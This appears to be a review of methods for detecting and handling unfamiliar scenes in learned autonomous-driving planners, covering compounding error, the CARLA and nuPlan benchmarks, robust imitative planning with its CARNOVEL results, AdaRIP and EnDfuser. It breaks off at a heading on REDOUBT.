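# Detecting and Handling Unfamiliar Scenes in Learned Driving Planners

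## Learned planners, unfamiliar scenes and how they are tested

A learned driving planner is a trained model that outputs the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers train it on recordings of people driving, so that its paths resemble those human drivers took in similar situations. The main alternative is a rule-based planner, whose behaviour engineers write by hand, for instance by combining a car-following formula with lane keeping. Learned planners are known to be weak in scenes that the recordings do not cover, such as a junction of an unusual shape, heavy fog, or a driver doing something that no recorded driver did. Since about 2020, researchers have built methods to detect such scenes before the car acts, and methods to drive safely in them. It is an open question whether detecting these scenes is easier than driving safely in them.

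### From recorded driving to a planned path

Some planners work directly from camera images and laser scans. Others receive a map and the position and speed of every nearby object. A planner that gets the simulator's true object positions instead of sensor data is called a privileged planner.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces PDM-Open, a very small learned planner whose parts are easy to see. Its input is the centreline of the route, sampled every metre for up to 120 metres ahead, and the car's own positions, velocities and accelerations over the previous two seconds. It receives no information about other vehicles. A small neural network turns this input into 16 points, one for every half second of the next eight seconds. Training on about 177,000 recorded samples adjusts the network to reduce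 the distance between its points and those the human driver passed through. Larger planners also take in other road users and the shapes of the surrounding lanes, but their output has much the same form. A separate controller then converts the path into steering and acceleration.

A model can also learn to assign a probability to every possible path instead of choosing a single one. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) train such a model on scenes paired with the path an expert took through each, raising the probability it gives to the expert's path. With either kind of model, the training data contains only situations that competent drivers got themselves into.

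Once a learned model controls the car, its own errors affect what it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that this breaks the usual statistical learning assumption that training and test examples come independently from one distribution. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a model that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's own drives. It shows that the total number of mistakes over T steps can grow with the square of T, up to T²ε rather than Tε. This is called compounding error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition that the learner makes one mistake and then stays lost for all the remaining steps.

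A planner that makes ten decisions a second takes 150 steps in a 15-second drive. If it makes one mistake per thousand steps, and a mistake does not affect later steps, it will make 0.15 mistakes on average. If the first mistake causes every later step to be a mistake too, the average is about 11. Under the same assumption, a 30-second drive has about 41, nearly four times as many.

*DART* (2017) recounts that an early self-driving car built by Pomerleau and colleagues would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover. But the T²ε error bound is a worst case, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points to settings where practitioners found plain imitation effective. How much errors compound depends on whether the car can recover from a mistake.

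The classic remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), by Ross and colleagues. The current model drives, an expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the next model trains on the old and new data together. The training data then includes the model's own mistakes and how to recover from them. If the expert could return to normal driving within a few steps of any mistake, the total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. The drawback for real cars is that a half-trained model has to drive into dangerous states before an expert can label them.

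Without such feedback, the theory has become somewhat more pessimistic. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study continuous actions, such as steering angles. They prove that in some systems the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system damps out disturbances on its own. The proofs use specially constructed systems, none of which is a car. They also found that three things reduce the effect: expert data that covers a wide range of states, models that generate actions by removing random noise step by step (diffusion policies), and carrying out several predicted actions in a row before computing new ones.

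Compounding error is also why planners are tested in two ways. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded one, and the car never acts on the plan. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out the plan, and the planner must continue from the resulting situation. PDM-Open does very well in open-loop tests, but in a closed-loop example from Dauner and colleagues, it starts to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

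### New scenes, new behaviour and the planner's own errors

A distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a model trained on and those it meets in use, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) scene is one unlike the training data. Each study chooses how different a scene must be to count as OOD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the training data from the conditions the vehicle was designed for. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the design conditions of a car for the European market. A rare sign that occurs in only a few training images is within those conditions, but the model may never have learned it.

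Often the scene itself is new, because the training recordings lack its road layout, its weather or an object in it. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) trained a planner called UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas and then ran it in other cities. On a scale where 1 is best, its open-loop score was 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston, 0.41 in Pittsburgh and 0.28 in Singapore. Its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 0.57 in Las Vegas to 0.18 in Singapore. Singapore arguably differs in more than scenery, because people drive on the left there, so the correct path through a similar-looking junction is different.

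A scene can be unfamiliar because other road users behave differently, even when the road is familiar. Imitation planners learn from recordings in which nobody responds to them. *CaRL* (2025) tested one such planner, Diffusion Planner, on the same streets with two kinds of traffic. It scored 90 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements, and 83 when they followed a formula and responded to the planner.

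Finally, the car's earlier errors can put it in a state that no recorded driver was in. For example, a car might be half a metre over the lane line and pointing at the kerb while the road, weather and traffic are all ordinary. A novelty score (a number that should be higher for OOD scenes) that used only the map and the other vehicles would miss the problem. In closed loop, these sources of unfamiliarity combine, because an unfamiliar road makes the first error more likely.

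### Two kinds of uncertainty

A planner can be uncertain even in a familiar scene. At a junction where recorded drivers turned left about as often as right, a well-trained model should give each turn about half the probability, and more recordings would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a lack of training data, and more data could remove it.

The usual way to tell them apart is to use an ensemble of models trained separately on the same task. Three models might each put 50% on a left turn at the familiar junction. At a junction whose shape is absent from the training data, they might put 90%, 50% and 10% on it. The average is 50% at both junctions, so it can't distinguish them, but the disagreement between the models can. Training pushes the models towards similar answers where there is data and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Filos and colleagues score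 this disagreement as the variance, across the ensemble, of the log-probability that each model gives to a plan.

A novelty score that mistook uncertainty between several plausible paths for unfamiliarity would raise an alarm at every busy junction, and a car that braked at each alarm would be a hazard. The opposite mistake, missing an unfamiliar scene, is harder to spot. A single model can assign 99% probability to one path in a scene unlike anything in its training data, and a novelty score based on its confidence would stay low. Ensembles reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because models trained on the same recordings can agree on the same wrong path.

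### CARLA: built towns and scripted trouble

CARLA is an open-source urban driving simulator with ready-made street layouts, buildings and vehicles, and with adjustable sensors and environmental conditions (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). Researchers can train a model in some of its artificial towns and test it in others. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) trained its model in Town 1 and tested it in Town 2, which has a different visual style. Researchers can also script hazards. The scenarios in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) include a loss of control on a bad road surface, construction or an open car door blocking the lane, and objects crossing in front of the car. According to *PRIBOOT* (2024), Leaderboard 2.0, a later version of CARLA's public ranking, made routes about ten times longer and packed more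 scenarios into them.

The main metric is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. According to *SimLingo* (2025), driving off the road reduces the completed share, and a route ends at once if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or runs out of time. The penalty factor has changed over the years, which makes studies harder to compare. Under the older rule, each infraction multiplies the score by a fixed number. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) lists 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses a different factor, 1/(1 + Σcn), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the weight for that type: 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object and 0.40 for a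 red light.

The choice of penalty formula affects what counts as good driving. Under the multiplying rule, a planner that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route earns 6 points if it stops for good after the first tenth, and only 0.6 if it finishes. With the *Safety2Drive* formula, stopping earns about 5.9 and finishing earns 12.5. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that Leaderboard 2.1 revised its penalty to reward finishing the route, after planners on Leaderboard 2.0 had scored at most 6.8 out of 100. Collisions still often lower the score twice, through the penalty and by blocking the route or using up the time limit.

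### nuPlan: replayed driving from four cities

nuPlan, the work of Karnchanachari and colleagues, starts from real driving: 1,282 hours from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with labels for 73 types of scenario. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds. Planners receive accurate object positions and a detailed map, so they are privileged planners. The recordings leave out heavy rain and night, and nuPlan is therefore a poor place to study unfamiliar weather. It suits unfamiliar cities and traffic much better.

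The benchmark has one open-loop mode and two closed-loop modes. In open loop the recording simply plays back, and the score counts how far the planned path and heading deviate from the human driver's, with a zero for the scenario if the deviation is too large. In non-reactive closed loop the car follows the planner while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. In reactive closed loop the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula:

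acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* a safety margin. A vehicle accelerates at close to its limit a on an open road, and accelerates less as it nears its target speed or as the gap shrinks towards the margin. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded trajectories even in this mode.

Both closed-loop modes use the same score, which starts as a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). Multipliers then reduce this average, in most cases to zero, if the planner is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against the traffic or fails to make progress. A drive that satisfies everything except the time-to-collision limit scores 11/16, or about 69 out of 100. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues,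 2025) also reports a success rate, the share of scenarios with a closed-loop score above zero.

Dauner and colleagues ran learned and rule-based planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and found that planners with good open-loop scores tended to have poor closed-loop ones. All the scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
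| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths from the IDM formula, simulates each one, and picks the best with a scoring function close to nuPlan's own, which surely helps it on this test. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that IDM planners may gain an unfair advantage in reactive mode, because the surrounding traffic uses the same formula. The last row also raises doubts about the traffic itself, because the path that a human actually drove loses 14 points once the other cars react, presumably because they no longer move as they did during the original drive. Dauner and colleagues call the replayed traffic excessively aggressive and the formula-driven traffic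 unrealistically passive. Peng and colleagues therefore replace the formula with learned models of other drivers.

The gap has narrowed since 2023. *CaRL* reports scores of 85 to 90 for imitation planners in non-reactive traffic. Its own planner, which learns by trial and error in simulation, scores 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The rule-based PDM-Closed still scores above 92 in both. These scores don't show how well rule-based planners handle unfamiliar scenes, since Dauner and colleagues note that they did not specifically test unseen towns or new types of scenario.

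### Scoring a novelty detector

Papers on detection often report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random novel scene above a random familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95, as used here, is the share of novel scenes that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means familiar.

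A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many novel scenes because one familiar scene has a high novelty score. For example, suppose five familiar scenes have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, where the 7 is a crowded but ordinary junction, and five novel scenes have scores of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The novel scene has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of a novel and a familiar scene, so AUROC is 92%. To accept at least 95% of the familiar scenes, the threshold has to accept all five, and so every score up to 7. It then also accepts the novel scenes with scores of 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 40%.

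Neither number depends on how common novel scenes are, but the share of a car's alarms that are false does. If one scene in a thousand is novel, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes raises about 50 false alarms for every novel scene the car meets. Both numbers also depend on which scenes the researchers label novel, and they may label a whole city novel, including streets where the planner drives well.

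### Notice, act, adapt

Filos and colleagues, who proposed robust imitative planning, divide the problem into identifying a distribution shift, recovering from it and adapting to it. Later work fits the same division, though some of it attempts only part of the problem.

Noticing an out-of-distribution (OOD) scene means giving the scene, or a plan made in it, a high novelty score before the car acts. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well the scores match labels of which scenes are OOD. Researchers can also check whether the score rises when the car is about to commit an infraction, which is closer to what a passenger would care about. A score can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

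Acting means choosing what the car does in the scene, with or without an alarm. It is measured by recovery, meaning that the car completes or safely ends the manoeuvre without a collision or other infraction, and only a closed-loop test can establish this. Stopping is the obvious cautious response, but the time limit in CARLA and the progress requirement in nuPlan both penalise it. A planner can also act well in an unfamiliar scene without a detector, if what it learned happens to apply there.

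Adaptation means changing the planner's parameters after it meets new conditions, and it is tested by comparing driving before and after the change. The planner needs data to learn from, which is scarce during a drive. In Filos and colleagues' method, the car queries a human expert when its uncertainty is too high, so it must detect an unfamiliar scene before it can adapt.

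## Robust imitative planning and the CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues proposed robust imitative planning (RIP) in 2020 to detect unfamiliar scenes and drive through them. RIP trains several models on the same recordings, uses their disagreement as a novelty score, and searches for a path to which none of the models gives a very low probability. Filos and colleagues tested it on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks they built in CARLA with road layouts that the training town lacks. RIP did better than a single model in all four task categories, but it still failed more than half of its roundabout attempts.

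### How a model scores a path

RIP builds on an earlier kind of learned planner, the deep imitative model. This is a neural network that receives a laser scan of the car's surroundings and can give any path a likelihood, which is high if the path resembles what the expert would do in that scene. Filos and colleagues write the likelihood as q(y|x), where x is the scene and y is the path, a list of future positions s₁ to s_T. The network computes it one position at a time:

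q(y|x) = N(s₁; μ₁, Σ₁) · N(s₂; μ₂, Σ₂) · … · N(s_T; μ_T, Σ_T)

Each N is a normal distribution (a bell curve) over the car's next position, with centre μ and spread Σ. The network computes each centre and spread from the scene and the earlier positions in the path. The chain of curves can represent a junction where drivers go left or right but never straight on, because once the first positions lean left, the network can centre the later curves further left. A single bell curve can't represent this junction because its peak would lie in the middle.

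Taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. Along one direction, a position two standard deviations from the centre of its curve lowers the log-likelihood by 2, and one four standard deviations away lowers it by 8. A path that strays far from the expected positions at even one step therefore gets a very low score.

A navigation system also gives the planner a goal location G. A second term, log p(G|y), increases as the end of the path y gets closer to G. The deep imitative model chooses the path with the highest sum of the two terms, and an ordinary controller steers the car along it. Filos and colleagues take the navigation system, the controller and exact knowledge of the car's position as given, so their tests don't cover errors in any of these.

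In a scene unlike the training data, nothing constrains a single network's likelihoods, and it may assign the highest one to a path that leaves the road.

### Several models, one plan

RIP trains K of these networks. Each starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the recordings, in which some scenes appear several times and others not at all. (Filos and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute, Monte Carlo dropout, which draws varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it.) The novelty score of a path is the variance across these K models:

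u(y) = Var[log q(y|x)]

To plan, RIP replaces the single model's log-likelihood with a combination of all K:

chosen path = the y with the highest value of ⊕ₖ log qₖ(y|x) + log p(G|y)

The symbol ⊕ stands for the engineer's chosen way of combining the models. The worst-case variant scores a path by the lowest of its K log-likelihoods, and the averaging variant uses their mean. Filos and colleagues also tested a best-case variant, which uses the highest, as a baseline.

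Suppose three models score three paths as follows, with all three paths ending equally close to the goal. The numbers are invented.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6.0 | −1 | 12.7 |
| y2 | −7 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −5.7 | −1 | 11.6 |
| y3 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 | −3 | 0.2 |

Planning with model 1 alone would select y1, and planning with model 2 alone would select y2. The worst-case and averaging variants both select y3, which neither model 1 nor model 2 scores highest but which gets a tolerable score from all three models. The best-case variant ties y1 and y2 and ranks both above y3. Filos and colleagues illustrate the method with a similar case, in which two of three models give their highest scores to paths that end in a crash, and ranking each path by its lowest score across the models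 selects the safe one.

The paper presents the averaging variant as Bayesian model averaging, which usually means averaging likelihoods. This variant instead averages log-likelihoods, which amounts to a geometric mean of the likelihoods. In the example above, an ordinary average of the likelihoods gives about 0.123 for y1, 0.123 for y2 and 0.039 for y3. It would narrowly favor y2, although models 1 and 3 give that path log-likelihoods of −7 and −9. An ordinary average can select a path because of one high likelihood, whereas a geometric mean can reject it because of one very low likelihood. The averaging variant is therefore much more cautious than its name suggests, which may be why it and the worst-case variant performed so similarly in the tests.

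Under the worst-case rule, one badly trained network that gives low scores to sensible paths can cause the planner to reject all of them. Filos and colleagues mention softer rules based on the worst few networks instead of the single worst, but don't report results for them.

The formulas also suggest a problem with the novelty score u, though this is an inference that Filos and colleagues did not test. Their algorithm computes u only for the path the planner has chosen. In the example that is y3, with a variance of 0.2, so the car would raise no alarm even if the models disagreed strongly about the other two paths. That would be the right outcome if y3 were a good path, but the models trained on the same town and can agree on a bad one. Searching for a path the models agree on also lowers the score that is meant to signal trouble. If all three models gave the chosen path −9, the variance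 would be zero, even though the path looks nothing like expert driving under any of them.

### Searching for a path, or picking from a list

A real planner has to search among infinitely many paths, so RIP starts with a random path and repeatedly shifts its positions in the direction that raises the combined score. Each shift requires running all K models, which is slow. In a post on their research group's website, Filos and colleagues list real-time estimation of epistemic uncertainty as an open problem, because querying several models may take too long when a decision is urgent.

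The same post includes a short sample program, with 8 positions per path and 20 shifts per plan, whose labels appear to be swapped. The branch labelled "worst case" takes the smallest of the negated scores and then minimises it, which is the best-case rule according to the paper's formula. In the example, it would choose y1 or y2 and never y3. The program is only a sketch and omits the step that shifts the path, so the mistake may well be only in the post. If the experiments had used the same lines, the worst-case and best-case results reported below would have to be swapped. The averaging variant would not change.

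A faster way to plan is to score a fixed list of paths and take the best one. *Robust Imitative Planning*, a 2019 workshop paper by Tigas, Filos and colleagues, used a list of 128 paths in an early version of the method and reported planning 400 times faster, fast enough for real-time use. Filos and colleagues returned to this idea in 2020. They grouped the expert's four-second paths from the training data into 64 clusters and used the centre of each as the list. Planning became 20 times faster and worked as well as the full search in familiar scenes. It was noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes, and they used the slow search for all the CARNOVEL tests.

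The paper gives little explanation for why the list failed. The 64 paths summarise how the expert drove in the training town, which has no roundabouts or turns at odd angles, so the list probably contains no path that follows such a road. In that case, the car would have no suitable path to choose even if the scoring were perfect. A correct alarm would help only if the planner had some other way to produce a path.

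### The CARNOVEL tasks

CARNOVEL defines unfamiliar scenes by road layout. All planners learn from the driving of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in Town 1, and are then tested on 27 tasks with features absent from that training: seven turns that are not right-angled, four hills, five roundabouts and eleven routes through a busy town. Each task has a fixed start and destination, and each planner attempts it ten times with a random initial state. The test is closed-loop and fairly strict, since an attempt succeeds only if the car reaches the destination without any infraction.

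Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL because the existing CARLA challenge let planners train on the scenarios used to test them. They report that two leading planners, trained in Town 1, solved that challenge almost perfectly in Town 2 but scored almost zero on roundabouts. However, their table shows that one of the two, the deep imitative model, succeeded on 20% of roundabout attempts. The drop is still large, and it shows that a second town with similar roads is a weak test of novelty.

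Filos and colleagues compared RIP with a single deep imitative model and three other planners. Conditional imitation learning maps the laser scan and a command such as "turn left" directly to driving. Learning by cheating trains a camera-based planner to copy a privileged planner, which they also tested. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Planner | Input | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
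|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | laser scan | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Learning by cheating | camera | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Its privileged teacher | true simulator state | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| Deep imitative model | laser scan | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| RIP, best case | laser scan | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| RIP, averaging | laser scan | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
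| RIP, worst case | laser scan | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The last four rows give the most informative comparison because those planners share the same sensor and the same kind of network. Worst-case planning raises the success rate on roundabouts from 20% to 42%, and the averaging variant succeeds in nearly every attempt on the hills. Weighted by the number of tasks, the single model succeeds in about 53% of attempts, the worst-case variant in 69% and the averaging variant in 70%. The best-case variant trains just as many models as the other two variants but succeeds in only about 51%. The benefit therefore seems to come from how RIP combines the models, not merely from having several.

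The privileged planner knows where everything is, yet it completes no roundabouts and hardly any hills or abnormal turns, so better perception would not have helped it there. In the busy town, where the difficulty lies mostly in the traffic (judging by the name), it does as well as RIP. It is therefore hard to tell how much of RIP's advantage in the busy town comes from handling unfamiliarity, and how much a better view of the other cars would have achieved without an ensemble.

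The infraction rates show a less clear pattern than the success rates. On abnormal turns, the averaging variant succeeds more often than the single model but commits more infractions per kilometre (7.9 against 5.6). On roundabouts, the worst-case variant's rate of 4.3 is lower than the single model's 6.2, but learning by cheating has a rate of 3.7 while completing only 8% of its attempts. A failed attempt may contain one infraction or several, and the rate depends on how far the car gets. Most of these figures also have error ranges nearly as large as the figures themselves.

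Filos and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-case variant's paths deviated from the recorded ones by 3.29 metres on average, compared with 3.64 for the single model. In Singapore, the averages were 3.43 and 3.82 metres. They acknowledge that they could not control how the benchmark splits its scenes, so they can't claim that the test scenes differ from the training scenes. The result shows better prediction on scenes the model had not trained on, which is a weaker claim than robustness to unfamiliar scenes.

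### What the error ranges cover

The success rates have error ranges, some of them wide. On abnormal turns, worst-case planning scores 87.1 ± 14.2 and the single model 74.3 ± 11.3. In the busy town, the averaging variant scores 64.5 ± 23.3 and the single model 47.1 ± 14.5. Filos and colleagues label these ranges as standard errors, which measure uncertainty in the average. If so, neither difference is convincing.

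The ranges, however, look more like standard deviations between rounds than standard errors, which would be only about a third as large. If the worst-case variant completed two of the five roundabouts in nine of its ten rounds and three in the other, its average would be 42% and the standard deviation between rounds 6.32 points, matching the reported average and range. If the single model completed one roundabout in eight rounds, none in one round and two in another, its average would be 20% and its standard deviation 9.43 points; the reported range is 9.42. Several other entries work out in the same way. This is an inference from the printed figures, and Filos and colleagues do not discuss it.

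If it is correct, luck in the starting state explains little of the difference on roundabouts. The larger doubt comes from the small number of roads. The worst-case variant usually completed two of the five roundabouts, and the single model usually one. On the hills, the averaging variant usually completed all four and the single model three. Ten attempts at the same roundabout give a good estimate of how a planner does there, but a poor one of how it would do on another roundabout. Both cautious variants beat the single model in all four categories, so it is fairly likely that the method helps, but how much it would help on other unfamiliar roads is much less certain.

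### Did the disagreement warn of crashes?

Filos and colleagues define separate scores for detection, recovery and adaptation. The detection score is the correlation between infractions and the model's uncertainty. The recovery score is the share of manoeuvres a method completes in novel scenes where planners that ignore epistemic uncertainty fail. The adaptation score is the improvement in success rate as the number of expert demonstrations grows.

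To test detection, the researchers collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They based this interval on research into how long drivers need to react. A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time. RIP's uncertainty was the variance across the ensemble. The single deep imitative model's was the negative log-likelihood of its own plan, which is high when the plan looks unlike expert driving. They plotted the accuracy of each measure as a crash detector at different thresholds and concluded that RIP's variance is a useful detector, while the single model's score can't detect crashes.

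This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The description of the test mentions only scenes that ended in a crash, and the plot's labels and caption don't mention crash-free driving. Without crash-free scenes, false alarms can't be counted, and a detector that raised the alarm at every moment of every drive would catch all 50 crashes. The methods also crashed in different scenes, so the two curves don't compare the two scores on the same data. Filos and colleagues also give no value for the correlation they define as the detection score.

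The test also doesn't show whether the variance separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones, because it covers only crashes. Comparing scores in Town 1 with scores on the CARNOVEL roads, and reporting an AUROC, would have answered that. REDOUBT, a later detector for nuPlan, uses this variance score as a baseline.

Filos and colleagues define the recovery score over scenes where planners that ignore epistemic uncertainty fail, so such planners should score zero by definition. They report a higher score for RIP than for the baselines, but the success rates in CARNOVEL are better evidence of recovery.

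The paper's appendix shows cases where RIP detected the shift but could not recover by itself. The pictures colour the car's path by uncertainty, which rises in these cases. Filos and colleagues conclude that measuring epistemic uncertainty and planning with it are not always enough. The workshop version by Tigas and colleagues explains that detecting uncertainty doesn't by itself determine what the car should do, short of stopping. These cases are direct examples of detection without safe action, but they are a few selected pictures, with no count of how many of RIP's failures followed a high uncertainty score. If most of the roundabout failures came without a high score, detection would have failed as well as recovery.

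### AdaRIP: asking an expert

For the cases that RIP can't handle, Filos and colleagues proposed an adaptive version called AdaRIP. It works as follows at every planning step:

1. The planner finds its best path, as in RIP.
2. It computes the variance of that path's log-likelihood across the models.
3. If the variance is above a threshold τ, it asks an expert for a path, drives that path instead of its own, and stores the scene and the expert's path.
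4. It then updates the models on the stored examples.

This resembles DAgger, except that AdaRIP queries the expert only when the novelty score is high, which should save a great deal of the expert's time. The algorithm doesn't specify how the models should learn from so few examples and allows any suitable method.

Filos and colleagues set τ on a validation dataset so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases. That is a sensible priority for safety, but missing very few cases may require a threshold so low that the car asks for help unnecessarily at many ordinary junctions. The crash test can't measure how often this would happen, since it appears to contain no ordinary driving. Like the choice of path, the detector fails when the models agree on a bad path, because the variance stays low and AdaRIP never asks for help.

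Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on one task from each category, choosing those where RIP did worst. The success rate rose as the number of demonstrations increased from zero to three. This is encouraging because three demonstrations are very few, but the experiment lacks some important comparisons. For example, they describe no planner that received the same number of demonstrations at random moments, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from asking at the right time or simply from seeing a demonstration of the test road.

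AdaRIP relies mostly on the expert to recover, and here the expert was CARLA's autopilot, the rule-based driver that produced the training data. The autopilot responds at once, whatever state the car is in. An idle human driver would need a few seconds to understand the situation before taking over, and an alarm four seconds before a crash leaves little time for that. Filos and colleagues suggest that the car could instead switch to a safe fallback, but they did not build or test one.

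Filos and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. AdaRIP is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns new examples gets worse at what it could do before, and it needs more examples than is desirable. The experiments address neither limit. A planner that has just learned a roundabout from three demonstrations might have become worse at the right-angled turns of Town 1, and its success rate on the roundabout wouldn't show this. Their later post still lists adapting from a handful of examples, without forgetting or giving up safety, as an open problem.

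Filos and colleagues discuss alternatives to learning on the road only briefly. Engineers can try to cover every possible configuration in a simulator beforehand, which has worked for simple robotic tasks but is impractical for driving. They can also train a model to translate unfamiliar scenes into familiar ones, but this comes with no guarantee for arbitrary changes. The argument for asking an expert instead is that repeated feedback should eventually cover any new condition the car meets, which holds only if the car asks in the right situations.

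### EnDfuser: 128 paths from one model

RIP's ensemble takes a lot of computation because every model has to score every candidate path. *Using Diffusion Ensembles to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, which generates many candidate paths with a single network. It adapts TransFuser++, a strong existing CARLA planner, keeping the part that processes camera images and laser scans and replacing the planning part with a diffusion model. The diffusion model turns random noise into a path of eight positions, a quarter of a second apart. Starting from 128 different noise samples gives 128 candidate paths for the same scene. A modern graphics card can process them in parallel, so producing 128 takes hardly longer than producing one.

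EnDfuser then follows one of the 128 candidates at random. Wintel and colleagues measure uncertainty as the variance of the speeds that the candidates imply. They added one safety rule that makes the car brake if the variance exceeds 1.5. They tested this in closed loop on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Red-light infractions per km | Timeouts per km |
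|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnDfuser | 69.6 | 92.0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| EnDfuser with braking rule | 70.1 | 90.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| TransFuser++ | 69 | 94 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The braking rule adds half a point, but this could be noise, since Wintel and colleagues give no spread between the three runs. With the rule, the car ran fewer red lights but completed slightly less of each route, as one would expect from extra braking. The rule can't have acted often, because a variance of even 1.0 occurs in fewer than 0.05% of frames, or under about 1,000 of the two million in a run. The published version, *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2026), reports a 1.7% gain from a simple safety rule on a different set of routes, the LAV benchmark. Its conclusion is also more cautious. Wintel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method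 could help improve the safety of driving decisions, and in 2026 that it can contribute to decision-making that takes uncertainty into account.

The spread of EnDfuser's 128 paths is an unreliable sign that a scene is unfamiliar. Calling these paths an "ensemble" is misleading because they are all samples from one network, while RIP's ensemble consists of separately trained networks. At a familiar junction where half the recorded drivers waited and half went, EnDfuser's paths will spread widely however many recordings it trains on. In an unfamiliar scene, it may produce 128 nearly identical wrong paths. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that EnDfuser can't distinguish uncertainty caused by lack of data from uncertainty inherent in the situation.

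Wintel and colleagues' own inspection of the 100 moments with the highest variance in one full run supports this. Most of these moments involved other vehicles or traffic lights, especially left turns across oncoming traffic, and they attribute the variance in these cases to the unpredictability of other road users. The planned paths also spread sideways wherever they extended past the last navigation point the car had received. The training data was ambiguous there because the car had no instruction about which way to go next. In 28 of the 100 cases, including some on empty highways, they could see no cause. Some of these may reflect a lack of training data, but the score can't be used to identify them.

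The spread is also an unreliable warning of crashes. In the 100 most uncertain moments of the inspected run, the car committed 6 infractions and nearly committed 3 more. Wintel and colleagues show one crash in which the variance rose beforehand, when the car swung too far into a lane where another vehicle was approaching fast from behind. But EnDfuser hit other vehicles 103 times over three full runs, about 34 per run. If the inspected run was typical, most of its collisions happened outside those 100 moments.

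Longest6 is a poor test of unfamiliar scenes because its routes lie in the same six towns as the training data. In the most relevant case that Wintel and colleagues report, the car changed lanes during a right turn, ignored a vehicle beside it and hit it, with no spike in the variance beforehand. They suspect that the training data contained too few situations of that kind. If they are right, the uncertainty came from a lack of data, and the variance among the 128 paths did not reveal it.

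## REDOUBT: detecting unfamiliar scenes on nuPlan

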